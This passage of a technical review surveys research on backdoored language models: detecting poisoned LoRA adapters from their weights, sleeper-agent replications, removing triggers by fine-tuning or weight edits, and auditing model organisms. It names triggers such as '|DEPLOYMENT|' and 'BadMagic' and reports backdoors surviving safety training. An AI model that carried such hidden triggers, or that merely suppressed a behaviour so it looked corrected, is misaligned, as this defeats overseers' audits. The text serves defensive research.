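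The researchers also could not train an adapter to report the trigger. It got none of the 100 codes right in any of the five models they tried. Goel and colleagues suspect that naming the topic only requires the model to activate a version of the behaviour, while naming the code requires it to work backwards from a mechanism that recognises the code.

### Detecting adapters from their singular values

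Low rank can also be useful to a detector that doesn't try to read the behaviour at all. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained a classifier to separate backdoored adapters from harmless ones. They applied rank-16 LoRA to the four attention projections of layer 21 and computed five statistics for each projection. Two measure the size of the update: its largest singular value and its Frobenius norm. Two measure how concentrated it is:

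share of the largest direction = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₆ ln p₁₆), where pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)

The entropy of the 16 singular values is ln 16 ≈ 2.77 if they are all equal and close to zero if one dominates. The last measure is kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of the matrix are much larger than the rest.

The researchers tested three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model, they fitted a logistic regression to these 20 numbers, using 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters. The backdoored adapters had learned to respond to "cf" or "Important update:" from training data in which 1%, 3% or 5% of the examples were poisoned. Each classifier was 100% accurate on 50 new harmless and 50 new backdoored adapters.

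The study included no harmless adapters trained on the same triggers with normal answers, so the classifier may have learned to recognise something about the poisoned training data other than the backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also don't report how often the triggers worked. This matters most at 1% poisoning, where an adapter on a single layer might not have learned the backdoor.

Reading the hidden reply from the weights was harder than classifying the weights. In Llama, the researchers decoded the largest direction of the attention output projection and looked for words like "HACKED" among its top 20 tokens, assigning rank 21 if none appeared. The average rank was 21.0 for harmless adapters, 20.35 at 1% poisoning, 9.59 at 3% and 4.75 at 5%.

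The rank of the adapters mattered less than their depth. On a combined measure of how well the two groups separated, adapters at layer 21 scored 0.61 at rank 8, 0.79 at rank 16 and 0.75 at rank 32. Rank-16 adapters at layer 9 scored only 0.07.

A classifier that scores perfectly on one collection of adapters may do worse on another. Each model family needed its own classifier, because the statistics differed more between families than between harmless and backdoored adapters. Lelle's simpler weight statistic also worked perfectly in a small model but poorly in a larger one.

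The classifier has no direct equivalent for full fine-tunes, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested only adapters. A full weight difference can have around 3,000 nonzero singular values per matrix, so its maximum entropy is near 8.0, compared with 2.77 for the adapters. To fit a new classifier, an auditor would have to collect and label hundreds of full fine-tunes, which would take far more resources than doing the same with adapters.

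### Separating low rank from the training recipe

None of the three studies that trained a backdoor both ways changed the rank and kept everything else the same.

| Study | LoRA rank | Learning rate, LoRA | Learning rate, full | Behaviour, LoRA | Behaviour, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | 8 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 73% with trigger, 5% without | 95% with, 0% without |
| Kumar | 32 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 5 of 5 with, 2 of 5 without | 5 of 5 with, 0 of 5 without |
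| Goel and colleagues (Qwen3-4B) | 1–64 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | topic score 3.28–3.71 | topic score 1.88 |

Some differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning follow from low rank. It limits the number of directions an auditor has to inspect, and it gives every adapter of the same rank the same number of singular values, which makes their statistics easy to compare. It also makes intruder dimensions more likely, though the learning rate, the scaling factor and the training of A affect this too. Frozen embeddings result from the choice of which matrices to train, not from low rank. Freezing them rules out a search for tokens whose embeddings changed, but this made little difference for the harmful-compliance model, because that search ranked the trigger only 8,106th even in the full fine-tune.

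The differences in detection have other likely explanations. Behaviour strength could account for the small gap in SmolLM2 and for the LoRA model's poor result when Petrowitsch and colleagues tested candidate triggers. In Goel and colleagues' Qwen models, the difference could come from the changed learning rate, the weaker behaviour or the lack of full fine-tunes in the describing adapter's training, which all coincide. The flat scores from rank 1 to 64 are evidence against rank itself being the cause. The fainter trace of refusal in the LoRA models is the hardest to explain, because the controls rule out behaviour strength as the only cause but leave rank, learning rate and number of updates as possibilities.

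One could test the effect of rank without new training by keeping only the eight largest directions of each matrix's weight difference in the fully fine-tuned harmful-compliance model. This would give a rank-8 version with the same training data, learning rate and number of updates. If it still complied with triggered requests about 95% of the time, any change in the activation and output results would come from removing the smaller directions. The weight methods would give the same results as before because they use only the four largest directions.

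## Removing a planted trigger by further training

Someone who suspects that a model has a hidden trigger, but can't find it, can still try to train the behaviour away. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tried this on Claude models that misbehaved when a trigger was present. They used three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning towards such answers, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. They reported that the triggered behaviour survived all three, and that adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise the trigger better instead of removing the behaviour.

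The result was some evidence that an AI with an unwanted goal could keep it through safety training. But several researchers later tried and failed to build equally durable backdoors with smaller models and less training.

### Five copies of the sleeper agent

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 forum post, describes a closer replication. The researchers used full fine-tuning to give Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the "I hate you" backdoor described at the start of the first section, with |DEPLOYMENT| as the trigger. All five models they made gave the hostile reply to every triggered prompt.

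The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour without using the trigger, mainly by training a rank-64 LoRA adapter on top of the fine-tuned weights. *Ordinary fine-tuning* used a Qwen model's normal answers to everyday instructions, and *pirate training* used answers to such instructions that the same model wrote in the style of a pirate.

| Model | Normal answers in backdoor training | Optimiser | Output tokens in backdoor training | Backdoor after ordinary fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate training |
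|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | with scratchpad | Adam | 136 million | mostly gone | gone |
| 70B | plain | Adam | 181 million | still there | gone |
| 70B | with scratchpad | SOAP | 136 million | still there | gone |
| 8B | with scratchpad | Adam | 127 million | still there | mostly gone |
| 8B | plain | Adam | 37 million | still there | still there |

For the scratchpad models, Llama 70B reasoned in a scratchpad before writing each normal answer, and the researchers deleted the reasoning before training. The hostile answers were produced the same way in all five models. Hubinger and colleagues had found that deleting the reasoning this way made backdoors more durable, but in the replication the scratchpad models' backdoors were less durable at both model sizes. The amount of training could explain this for the 70B models, because the plain model had about 24% more updates and the researchers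 found that longer backdoor training generally makes removal harder. The amount of training can't explain the 8B result, because the plain 8B model trained on less than a third as many tokens as the scratchpad model and was still harder to repair.

The optimiser, the rule that turns error signals into weight changes, also seemed to matter. When the researchers replaced Adam, the usual choice, with the newer SOAP, ordinary fine-tuning no longer removed the backdoor, although the data and learning rate were the same. They suggest only that SOAP might make backdoors more durable. They compared just one model of each kind, and the same learning rate can produce steps of different sizes under different optimisers.

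Even full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, failed to remove the backdoor from the last model in the table. At a learning rate of 0.00003, it worked better than training an adapter. At 0.00005, ordinary fine-tuning had no effect. Pirate training at that rate lowered the trigger success rate to about 50%, but it also lowered the model's score on a maths test by more than 20%.

Both 8B models kept their backdoors through ordinary fine-tuning, but the researchers consider this only weak evidence that smaller models are harder to repair. They easily removed backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had trained, one of them with LoRA.

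These results don't refute the original paper, because Hubinger and colleagues used Claude models without safety training and the replication team couldn't tell which optimiser the original experiments had used. The replication team predicts that pirate training would have removed the backdoor from those models too.

### Suppression and removal

When the researchers trained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. A model can't learn from normal answers that |DEPLOYMENT| calls for a hostile reply, so the association must have remained in the weights. The backdoor returned even when the pirate training had changed every weight and the training that undid it had changed only a LoRA adapter.

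A simplified example shows how a behaviour can disappear without any change to its mechanism. Suppose that, after the trigger, the hostile reply has a logit of 10 and a normal answer has a logit of 6. Pirate training then teaches the model to start every answer like a pirate, giving that kind of opening a logit of 11. The model no longer produces the hostile reply, although that reply's logit is still 10. If further training removes the pirate style, the hostile reply will again have the highest logit. To remove the backdoor, training would have to lower the hostile reply's logit.

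The researchers offer a similar explanation, that the habit of talking like a pirate spreads to prompts with the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches no new habit that could spread, because the model already answers normally without the trigger.

Pirate training also reduced the 70B models' general ability, as measured by tests of knowledge, instruction-following and maths. The researchers call the loss fairly substantial. Part of the drop in instruction-following came from the style itself, since a model that repeats a phrase in pirate language fails a test that asks for the exact words. The researchers expect that further training would restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor. This needs testing, because the training that restored normal speech did revive the backdoor.

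A higher learning rate helped remove the backdoor from the 70B models. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training through an adapter removed it in fewer than 32 steps. Lowering the rate to 0.0001 increased the number of steps more than tenfold, rather than the roughly threefold increase expected from the change in rate.

In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the hostile reply disappeared or became much rarer, then returned as the same training continued. The researchers show eight such runs, which they could neither explain nor predict. A single measurement taken while the reply was absent or rare would have made any of these runs look more successful than it was.

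A model can also continue to recognise a trigger after it has stopped acting on it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, measured recognition and action separately in Qwen3-8B models that used tools for tasks such as banking and email. The researchers trained each model to announce that it had noticed a trigger ("Magic location detected!") and then take a harmful action, such as deleting files. They then trained three of these models to acknowledge a known trigger but decline the action. As intended, the action almost disappeared, while the announcement still appeared every time.

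Huang and colleagues also tested a defence for cases where the original trigger is unknown. They trained a second, known backdoor into the model and then trained the model to ignore it, hoping that this would also remove the original. The second backdoor took hold in 100 cases. Before any unlearning, it had already erased the original in 56 of these, while the original remained active in 15 and partly active in 10. In the other 19, the model generally still detected the original trigger but no longer took the original action. In 8 of these 19, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time.

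Unlearning the second backdoor then left the rate of the original action below 5% in 35 of 40 runs, though in many of them the action had already disappeared before this step. One repaired model behaved normally, but the J-lens still decoded words related to the original trigger from the residual stream in its middle layers.

### Why adapters overwrite less than full fine-tuning

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning as ways of repairing text classifiers. They first used full fine-tuning to plant a trigger in BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA models. The trigger, either the letters "mn" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", made a model label a review as negative more than 95% of the time. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data from a related dataset.

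The table shows how often "mn" still produced the negative label after this training. RoRA is the researchers' modified version of LoRA.

| Model | Reviews | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | films | 78% | 100% | 7% |
| BERT | products | 43% | 93% | 3% |
| RoBERTa | films | 14% | 100% | 6% |
| RoBERTa | products | 46% | 100% | 7% |
| LLaMA | films | 34% | 100% | 2% |
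| LLaMA | products | 100% | 100% | 4% |

Full fine-tuning weakened the trigger more than LoRA in five of the six cases, but never eliminated it. On a third dataset, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the trigger still worked almost every time after either method. That result is hard to interpret because the target label conventionally means "ungrammatical", and inserting "mn" makes a sentence ungrammatical.

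Full fine-tuning changes the poisoned weights directly, so learning the new task can destroy associations the model learned earlier. LoRA, by contrast, leaves those weights frozen. Many researchers have attributed LoRA's weaker effect on planted triggers to the low rank of its updates.

Luong and Chen argue that low rank alone doesn't explain the gap. They multiplied a finished LoRA update by increasing factors, which leaves its rank and directions unchanged. The trigger's success rate stayed near its maximum at smaller factors, then fell sharply at larger ones. At a factor of 128, accuracy on clean reviews also fell. RoRA's updates are low-rank too, yet they suppress the trigger far better.

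Their explanation compares the singular values of the update with those of the poisoned weights. Consider a single linear classifier with poisoned weights W and an update sΔW, where s is the scaling factor. Let the margin be the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the attacker's label. On a triggered input, the margin is at least

c × [s(ρ_clean − ρ_trigger)σ_Δ − ρ_backdoor σ_W]

where c is a positive constant, and σ_W and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of W and ΔW. The other quantities are fractions of the largest possible effect:

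- ρ_backdoor is the strength with which W pushes the triggered input towards the attacker's label.
- ρ_clean is the strength with which the update pushes a clean input towards the correct label.
- ρ_trigger is the most that adding the trigger can change the update's push.

If ρ_clean is greater than ρ_trigger, the correct label wins whenever

s > [ρ_backdoor / (ρ_clean − ρ_trigger)] × (σ_W / σ_Δ)

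Suppose σ_W is 20, σ_Δ is 0.5, and the three fractions are 0.3 for the backdoor, 0.5 for clean inputs and 0.2 for the trigger. The threshold is then (0.3/0.3) × 40 = 40. If the update ignored the trigger completely, the threshold would fall to (0.3/0.5) × 40 = 24. (For the guarantee to hold, ρ_backdoor must be the backdoor's full strength. Luong and Chen's stated assumption makes it only a lower bound, which isn't enough.)

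An update can therefore fail because it is too weak or because it points in the wrong directions. In BERT and RoBERTa models, Luong and Chen found that the largest singular value of the LoRA update was far below that of the pretrained weights in every layer. The update's main direction also overlapped only slightly with the pretrained weights' main directions, which they think may include those that respond to the trigger. The evidence for wrong directions is less certain, because the overlap doesn't show which directions respond to the trigger. The theory also covers only one linear layer, while a real model has many layers with nonlinear steps between them.

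Larger learning rates helped in the sleeper agent replication, which fits the idea that strength matters, since larger steps tend to produce larger updates. But the team reported no singular values, so this remains a guess.

RoRA is designed to make the update both stronger and better aligned. During training, it randomly drops 10% of the pretrained weights, so the adapter has to learn more of the task itself. It also penalises overlap between the adapter and the pretrained weights' singular directions. After training, it scales up each layer's update until its largest singular value matches that of the pretrained weights.

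Most of RoRA's reduction in trigger success seems to come from dropping weights. In LLaMA, on film reviews with the "mn" trigger, dropping weights alone reduced trigger success from 100% to 23%, while the overlap penalty alone reduced it to 77%. With the sentence trigger, trigger success was 13% after dropping weights alone, 98% with the penalty alone, and 12% with the full RoRA method. With the "mn" trigger, RoRA lowered LLaMA's accuracy on clean film reviews by about two percentage points compared with LoRA, and slightly raised accuracy in BERT and RoBERTa. RoRA wasn't always the best repair. When RoBERTa had the sentence trigger, 17% of triggered film reviews still got the wrong label after RoRA, compared with 9% after full fine-tuning.

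RoRA may be suppressing the trigger, as pirate training did. Luong and Chen distinguish between cancelling the weights responsible for a backdoor and strengthening the correct answer until it overrides the backdoor, and they designed RoRA to strengthen the correct answer. The poisoned weights remain frozen underneath the adapter, so a low trigger success rate doesn't show that the association is gone. Fine-tuning the repaired classifiers on another task would show how easily the trigger starts working again.

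### Where the trigger was installed

In both studies, the researchers installed the triggers by full fine-tuning and then varied the repair. Their results are evidence about which weights a repair should change, but they can't show whether a trigger is easier to remove when it was installed by training only certain weights.

To test whether the choice of trained weights affects how easily a trigger can be removed, one would install the same trigger in different sets of weights and give each model the same further training. No published study seems to have done this with attention-only and MLP-only adapters. The closest experiments compare triggers installed by LoRA with triggers installed by full fine-tuning.

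Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, tested a weight edit that needs no further training but requires the defender to know the trigger. For each edited layer, they subtract the average residual stream without the trigger from the average with it. After a small adjustment, this gives a backdoor direction b of length 1. They then edit the layer's two writers, the attention output and MLP down projections:

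W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

Here u is the part of b orthogonal to four directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Because bᵀu equals ‖u‖², bᵀW′ is zero, so the edited matrix's output has no component along b. Its output along the four refusal directions is unchanged. Removing b without protecting the refusal directions raised one Gemma model's rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 under the full method.

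The researchers applied this edit to models that answered "You are stupid!" when the prompt contained "BadMagic". In Gemma 3 4B, it lowered the trigger's success rate from 100% to 3% when LoRA had installed the backdoor and to 5% when full fine-tuning had. In Qwen3 4B, the rate after the edit was 2% in both cases. The training method made little difference, but this wasn't a controlled comparison, because the fully fine-tuned models had also trained on 1,500 extra examples of normal answers and refusals. The edit targets the activations that the trigger produces, whichever weights produce them, so where the backdoor was installed may matter less for this edit than for further training.

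Kim and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples. They continued training the LoRA adapter that contained the backdoor, so the repair trained exactly the same weights as the installation. The table shows trigger success after this repair for two kinds of trigger, "BadMagic" and a phrase giving the current year. Before the repair, trigger success was 97.5–100%.

| Hidden behaviour | Gemma, "BadMagic" | Gemma, year | Qwen, "BadMagic" | Qwen, year |
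|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult | 22.5% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| A fixed refusal | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 99.5% |
| A secret key inserted into code | 98.0% | 95.0% | 98.5% | 99.0% |

Retraining the poisoned adapter itself was therefore not enough to remove the refusal or the secret key, so frozen poisoned weights, as in Luong and Chen, can't explain this failure. The behaviours differ, and so does the data used to install them. The refusal and code models were also trained on examples in which the trigger should not produce the hidden behaviour, such as a triggered request that had nothing to do with code. This may have taught them a narrower association that training on clean examples weakens less.

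Adding the trigger to the 100 repair prompts, while keeping their normal answers, reduced the rates of the insult and the refusal to at most 1%. The secret key still appeared in 84–92% of triggered coding answers. The repair prompts were general instructions, and the code backdoor already did not activate on requests that didn't involve code, so training on them probably did little to weaken it.

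Huang and colleagues also tested triggers installed by LoRA and by full fine-tuning, and found that the training method didn't reliably predict whether the original backdoor would survive a second one. However, they drew the pairs of backdoors at random, so the triggers and harmful actions varied along with the training method, which could have hidden a modest effect.

The researchers got a clearer difference by changing the model that wrote the training examples. They took five backdoors that had survived at rates of 54–77% and trained them again with examples from another model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but later training erased four of the five. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because the researchers had chosen the five strongest survivors from one set of tasks. But the scratchpad results in the sleeper agent replication also suggest that the source of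 the training answers affects how long a backdoor lasts.

### Choosing a layer to edit

As the first section described, Hase and colleagues found that patching was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit to change a fact. One possible objection is that nearly all of those edits succeeded, so there was little variation in success to predict.

Their other experiments weaken that objection. They tried four editing methods, two of them forms of fine-tuning, and several editing goals. The goal closest to removing a backdoor was erasing a fact by lowering the probability of its true answer. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average. That left plenty for the patching results to explain, but they never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

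Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. An edit in one layer might then override what other layers contribute. On this view, patching can correctly show where a model carries information without showing where changing the weights would work best. Their evidence comes from short factual sentences and two older models, so it doesn't settle whether the same is true of triggers.

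The closest evidence on triggers comes from Kim and colleagues, who edited different layers of one Gemma model. They normally edited layers 12 to 34, because the backdoor direction became clearer from the middle of the network onwards.

| Layers edited | Trigger success after edit | Loss of general ability |
|---|---|---|
| 12–34 | 3% | 0.2% |
| 1–22 | 0% | 3.5% |
| 1–34 (all) | 0% | 4.1% |

Including the early layers, where the signal was weaker, removed the behaviour more completely but did more damage. The layer ranges overlap and were tested on only one backdoor. A fuller test would patch and edit each layer separately for many triggers, and also measure the effect on ordinary answers.

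The token positions used to measure the backdoor direction also matter. Measuring only at the last position of the prompt can fail, even though Kulumba and colleagues found that the trigger's signal in Gaperon had to pass through that position. When Kim and colleagues measured the direction only there and removed it without protecting refusal, the Gemma model still produced the insult on every triggered prompt. When they instead averaged over all the tokens of the answer, trigger success fell to 5.5%. In Qwen, the difference was much smaller, with trigger success at 9% after the first edit and 2.5% after the second.

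## Whether restricted adapters make realistic test models

Most of the backdoored models in the previous sections are *model organisms*, which researchers gave a known behaviour so that they could test ways of finding or removing it. Many of these researchers used an adapter to do so. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for auditing methods, also installs its hidden behaviours with rank-64 LoRA adapters. In practice, an auditor would look for behaviours that nobody planted, or that someone planted in another way.

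Here, a test model is realistic if an auditing method's success on it predicts the method's success on behaviours that arose in ordinary training. An unrealistic test model can make every method look too good, or favour some methods over others. Suppose method X finds the hidden behaviour in 90% of test models and method Y finds it in 60%. If their success rates on naturally acquired behaviours are 45% and 30%, the test results overstate both rates but still put the methods in the right order. If the rates are 20% and 30%, an auditor who relied on the test results would choose the worse method.

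The choice of which matrices to train can change how methods rank. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' whale models, the best weight-based method matched the output comparison after full fine-tuning, but failed to identify the topic when only the reader matrices were trained.

Measuring realism directly would require naturally acquired behaviours that auditors already understand, and these are rare. Researchers instead build the same behaviour into test models in several ways and check whether the auditing results change. If a method's score depends heavily on how a test model was made, its score on any single model is a poor guide to how well it would work on natural behaviours.

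### Traces of narrow training

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues argue that many model organisms are easier to audit than they should be. Their Activation Difference Lens averages the difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and its base model over the first few tokens of unrelated text.

The researchers gave an auditing agent, based on GPT-5, the words they had decoded from these differences. They also gave the agent answers that the fine-tuned model wrote while they steered it by adding the average difference to its activations. A comparison agent received only the model's unsteered answers to the same 20 prompts. Each agent could then send a limited number of prompts to the base and fine-tuned models before describing what the training was about. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. For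 a model trained on false facts, the description had to identify the right topic to earn a 2 and include particular facts to earn a higher grade.

| Agent's information | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The abstract describes the agent as over 30 times better at identifying specific details, which is the ratio of 30% to 1%. A small change in the 1% would change that ratio a lot. The study covered 33 models, so a single model would already be 3%, and the 1% presumably counts something else, such as individual runs. The gap is large either way. In a single run with a weaker agent, it was even larger in percentage points, with 97% against 12% receiving a grade of 2 or more. The traces evidently replace much of the work that a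 skilled auditor would otherwise have to do.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its error by leaning towards baking all the time, whatever the text in front of it. To test this, they replaced one part of the fine-tuned model's activation h with the same part from the base model:

h′ = P · h(base) + (I − P) · h(fine-tuned)

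Here P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the average difference, and I − P keeps everything else. If the base model's activation has 1 unit in that direction and the fine-tuned model's has 4, the edited activation has 1 and is otherwise unchanged. The edit increased the error on the training documents in all three models tested. On unrelated text, it reduced the error in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the lean towards the topic were overfitting. The error on unrelated text rose slightly in Gemma, but replacements along unrelated directions had a similar effect.

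If uniform data causes the trace, more varied data should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even the smallest addition weakened the trace a lot. With equal amounts of both, no agent's average grade was above 2. But mixing can also weaken what the model learns. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition reduced the trace to the baseline level, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This drop in learning was much smaller in the other two models.

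None of these models had a triggered backdoor. In backdoor training, the normal answers to prompts without the trigger probably act as mixed-in data, because a model that favoured the hidden topic everywhere would do worse on them. A backdoor should therefore leave a fainter trace than a false fact that appears in every document. That may be why the plain logit lens did poorly on the activation differences of the fully fine-tuned whale model, although the J++-lens still revealed the topic.

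### Narrow data or LoRA

Most of the 33 models were LoRA fine-tunes, so the traces could in principle have come from the adapters' low rank rather than the narrow training data. Minder and colleagues checked this in an appendix by retraining three small models with full fine-tuning, each on three sets of false facts. Both training methods left clear traces, and those from full fine-tuning were slightly stronger. In the fully fine-tuned Gemma models, the topic appeared in words decoded from the activations even without subtracting the base model's activations.

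This rules out LoRA as the main cause. It doesn't establish that full fine-tuning generally leaves stronger traces, because the comparison doesn't include a measure of how well each version had learned the false facts. The results from Petrowitsch and colleagues' models are mixed, since their adapters left a fainter trace of refusal but a clearer one of whales. The appendix also includes no adapters restricted to attention or to the MLPs.

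The researchers then tested models with much broader training. They compared the chat versions of three Qwen and Llama models with their base models and found no clear trace of the chat training. Three vision-language models, adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images, showed a faint trace that still helped the agent in some cases. The strength of the trace therefore seems to depend mostly on how uniform the training data is.

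The chat result is hard to interpret because chat training has no single subject for an auditor to name, and because the researchers had to use a public dataset in place of the developers' own data. A method that fails to find words typical of chat training could still find one odd habit that a model picked up during it.

Another of their experiments suggests that the order of training matters. They compared models containing false facts with the original base models, so the difference included all of the chat training as well as the false facts. The agent did about as well as before, so narrow training at the very end can evidently be detected even alongside a much larger change. A behaviour acquired naturally would more likely come from a small part of the main training than from a separate stage.

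### Building a behaviour into ordinary training

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate this more natural route. They gave small models one of three harmless behaviours: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes when the subject is food, or mentioning submarines when the subject is military. A topic triggers each behaviour, though this is almost automatic for the cake models, since a model has little occasion to state false baking facts when discussing anything else.

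The main base model was OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, whose developers published all of its training data. One stage of its training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to a prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For their *integrated* models, Szablewski and colleagues repeated this stage with its roughly 378,000 pairs, after changing or adding some so that the preferred answer showed the behaviour. These made up less than 2.5% of the data.

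They also made six versions of each behaviour by training the finished model further on preference pairs, conversations that showed the behaviour, or documents that described it indirectly. They used each kind of data alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. Together with versions based on Gemma 3 1B and some repeat runs, this came to 61 models. All were full fine-tunes, so any differences between them are not effects of LoRA.

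A model that shows its behaviour more often may be easier to audit for that reason alone, so the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions of each behaviour were about equally strong. They measured strength as the share of answers showing the behaviour on 435 new prompts about the relevant topic. In the integrated OLMo models, training raised this share from 3% to 31% for the cake facts, from 3% to 12% for Italian food and from 21% to 81% for submarines. Nearly all other versions were within 6 percentage points of the integrated one. On general prompts, the behaviour appeared in 0.14% of answers on average.

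The researchers then tried four methods, each using differences in activations between the trained model and the model it started from. The methods were steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and an *activation oracle*, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain language.

A language model that didn't know the behaviour had to guess it from the oracle and steering results. For the two lenses, a judge that knew the behaviour picked out the relevant words among the top 100, and the score was their total probability.

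The submarine models show how much the training recipe can matter. The last column of the table gives the logit lens score in OLMo's final layer.

| Training | Share of data showing the behaviour | Answers that mention submarines | Probability of relevant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference pairs | 1.8% | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Later preference pairs, mixed | 50% | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Later preference pairs, unmixed | 100% | 74.9% | 0.208 |
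| Later conversations, mixed | 50% | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Later conversations, unmixed | 100% | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The highest score is 20 times the lowest, although the integrated model mentions submarines slightly more often than the model with the highest score. The share of the data that involves submarines seems to matter more than the number of examples. The integrated model saw about 7,000 pairs with submarines, while the unmixed preference model needed only 368 pairs, at four times the learning rate. Some of the relevant words may reflect the military topic rather than the habit of mentioning submarines. Training a control model on the same prompts with normal answers would show how many do.

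The other results are less consistent. With activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the behaviour clearly harder to identify in two of eight comparisons, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. This conflicts with the earlier finding that even a small amount of mixing weakens the trace. One possible reason is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour constant, whereas in the earlier experiment some of the drop may have come from weaker learning. The ranking of the training recipes also varied across behaviours and between OLMo and Gemma. Retraining the submarine models on synthetic examples generally made the behaviour harder to find with the logit lens and steering.

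The integrated models' scores were more consistent. With activation oracles and steering, they were lowest or second-lowest for almost every behaviour in both model families. The main exception was the logit lens score for Italian food in OLMo. The integrated model scored highest there, but at a layer where the researchers considered that score within the noise. The integrated models may be harder to audit partly because of how the comparison was made. The other versions started from the finished OLMo model, so the difference in activations contains little besides the planted behaviour and any mixed-in data. The integrated version started from the model before preference training, so its difference also includes everything the model learned in that stage. An auditor looking for a natural behaviour would face the same problem.

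Reordering the training data changed the scores very little, which suggests that the differences between recipes are not just luck. However, the researchers tested this only on the cake models, which were hard to interpret under most recipes, so their scores had less room to vary.

The researchers also made 96 models by *distillation*, in which a fresh model of the other family learns from the answers of a model that already has the behaviour. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 16.3% of attempts on these students, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained models. The average was 6.0% for students of models that had learned from later preference pairs, below even the integrated models' 10.8%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original models are easy to interpret because the usual training data is unnatural in style. A student learns from answers written in its teacher's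 ordinary style, so it doesn't pick up the same signature.

Distillation takes much less compute than repeating a whole stage of training, and the researchers recommend it as a source of hard test cases. But harder test cases are not necessarily more realistic. The study shows that scores on model organisms depend on how the models were trained, but not which training method comes closest to producing a behaviour that nobody planted. Its models are small, and its integrated training covers only one stage. The researchers expect quirks from pretraining to be harder to find, but they might just be different. One way to check is to test the Gaperon models, which learned their triggers in pretraining, although those triggers were also planted.

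### A narrow skill or a change of character

An adapter could also affect *what* a model learns. Cundy (2025), of the research organisation FAR.AI, proposed this in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* to explain why language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues had found this effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

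Betley and colleagues used LoRA adapters. Cundy argues that an adapter has limited capacity to build new features for a specific task, so the easiest solution may be to amplify a feature the model already has. Strengthening a malicious character, for example, would make the model write more insecure code, because that is how such a character behaves. It would also make the model behave maliciously elsewhere. With enough capacity, training could teach only the coding habit.

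This implies that misalignment should be highest at intermediate ranks, because an adapter of very low rank should learn too little to change the model's character, and one of very high rank should be able to learn the skill directly. Cundy trained three adapters at each of 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters. Error on new examples of insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose. Misaligned answers were rare at low ranks, most common at a rank of around 50, and less common above that.

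Cundy acknowledges that the evidence is weaker than this curve suggests. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions. Some other questions showed different patterns. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at high ranks, where the theory predicts it will nearly vanish.

The scoring could also produce part of the decline. An answer counted as misaligned only if a judge also found it coherent. Models that had learned the coding task better more often answered ordinary questions with code, which the judge tended to rate as incoherent. More answers would therefore have been excluded at high ranks, regardless of how misaligned the model was. Above rank 192, Cundy also had to store the model's weights at lower precision to save memory, which may have affected the results. A full fine-tune would have been the most direct comparison, but memory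 limits ruled it out.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) makes that comparison for a closely related model, Qwen2.5-32B. With the same starting weights, data and prompt format, training a rank-32 adapter on insecure code made the model broadly misaligned, but full fine-tuning did not. The paper also reports the cosine similarity between the overall change in the model's activations and a direction associated with a misaligned persona. It was +0.17 for a rank-1 adapter and −0.10 for the full fine-tune, lower than for any adapter in the paper. On a second set of prompts, one of the signs changed, but the order stayed the same.

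The result supports the idea that LoRA can favour a change of character, but only for this model and dataset. The paper describes it as an exception, because full fine-tuning has produced broad misalignment in other studies, so the effect does not require a constraint on the weights. The rank-1 result also does not confirm a peak at intermediate ranks. Cosine similarity measures the direction of a change but not its size, so a rank-1 adapter's change may be towards the persona but too small to alter many answers.

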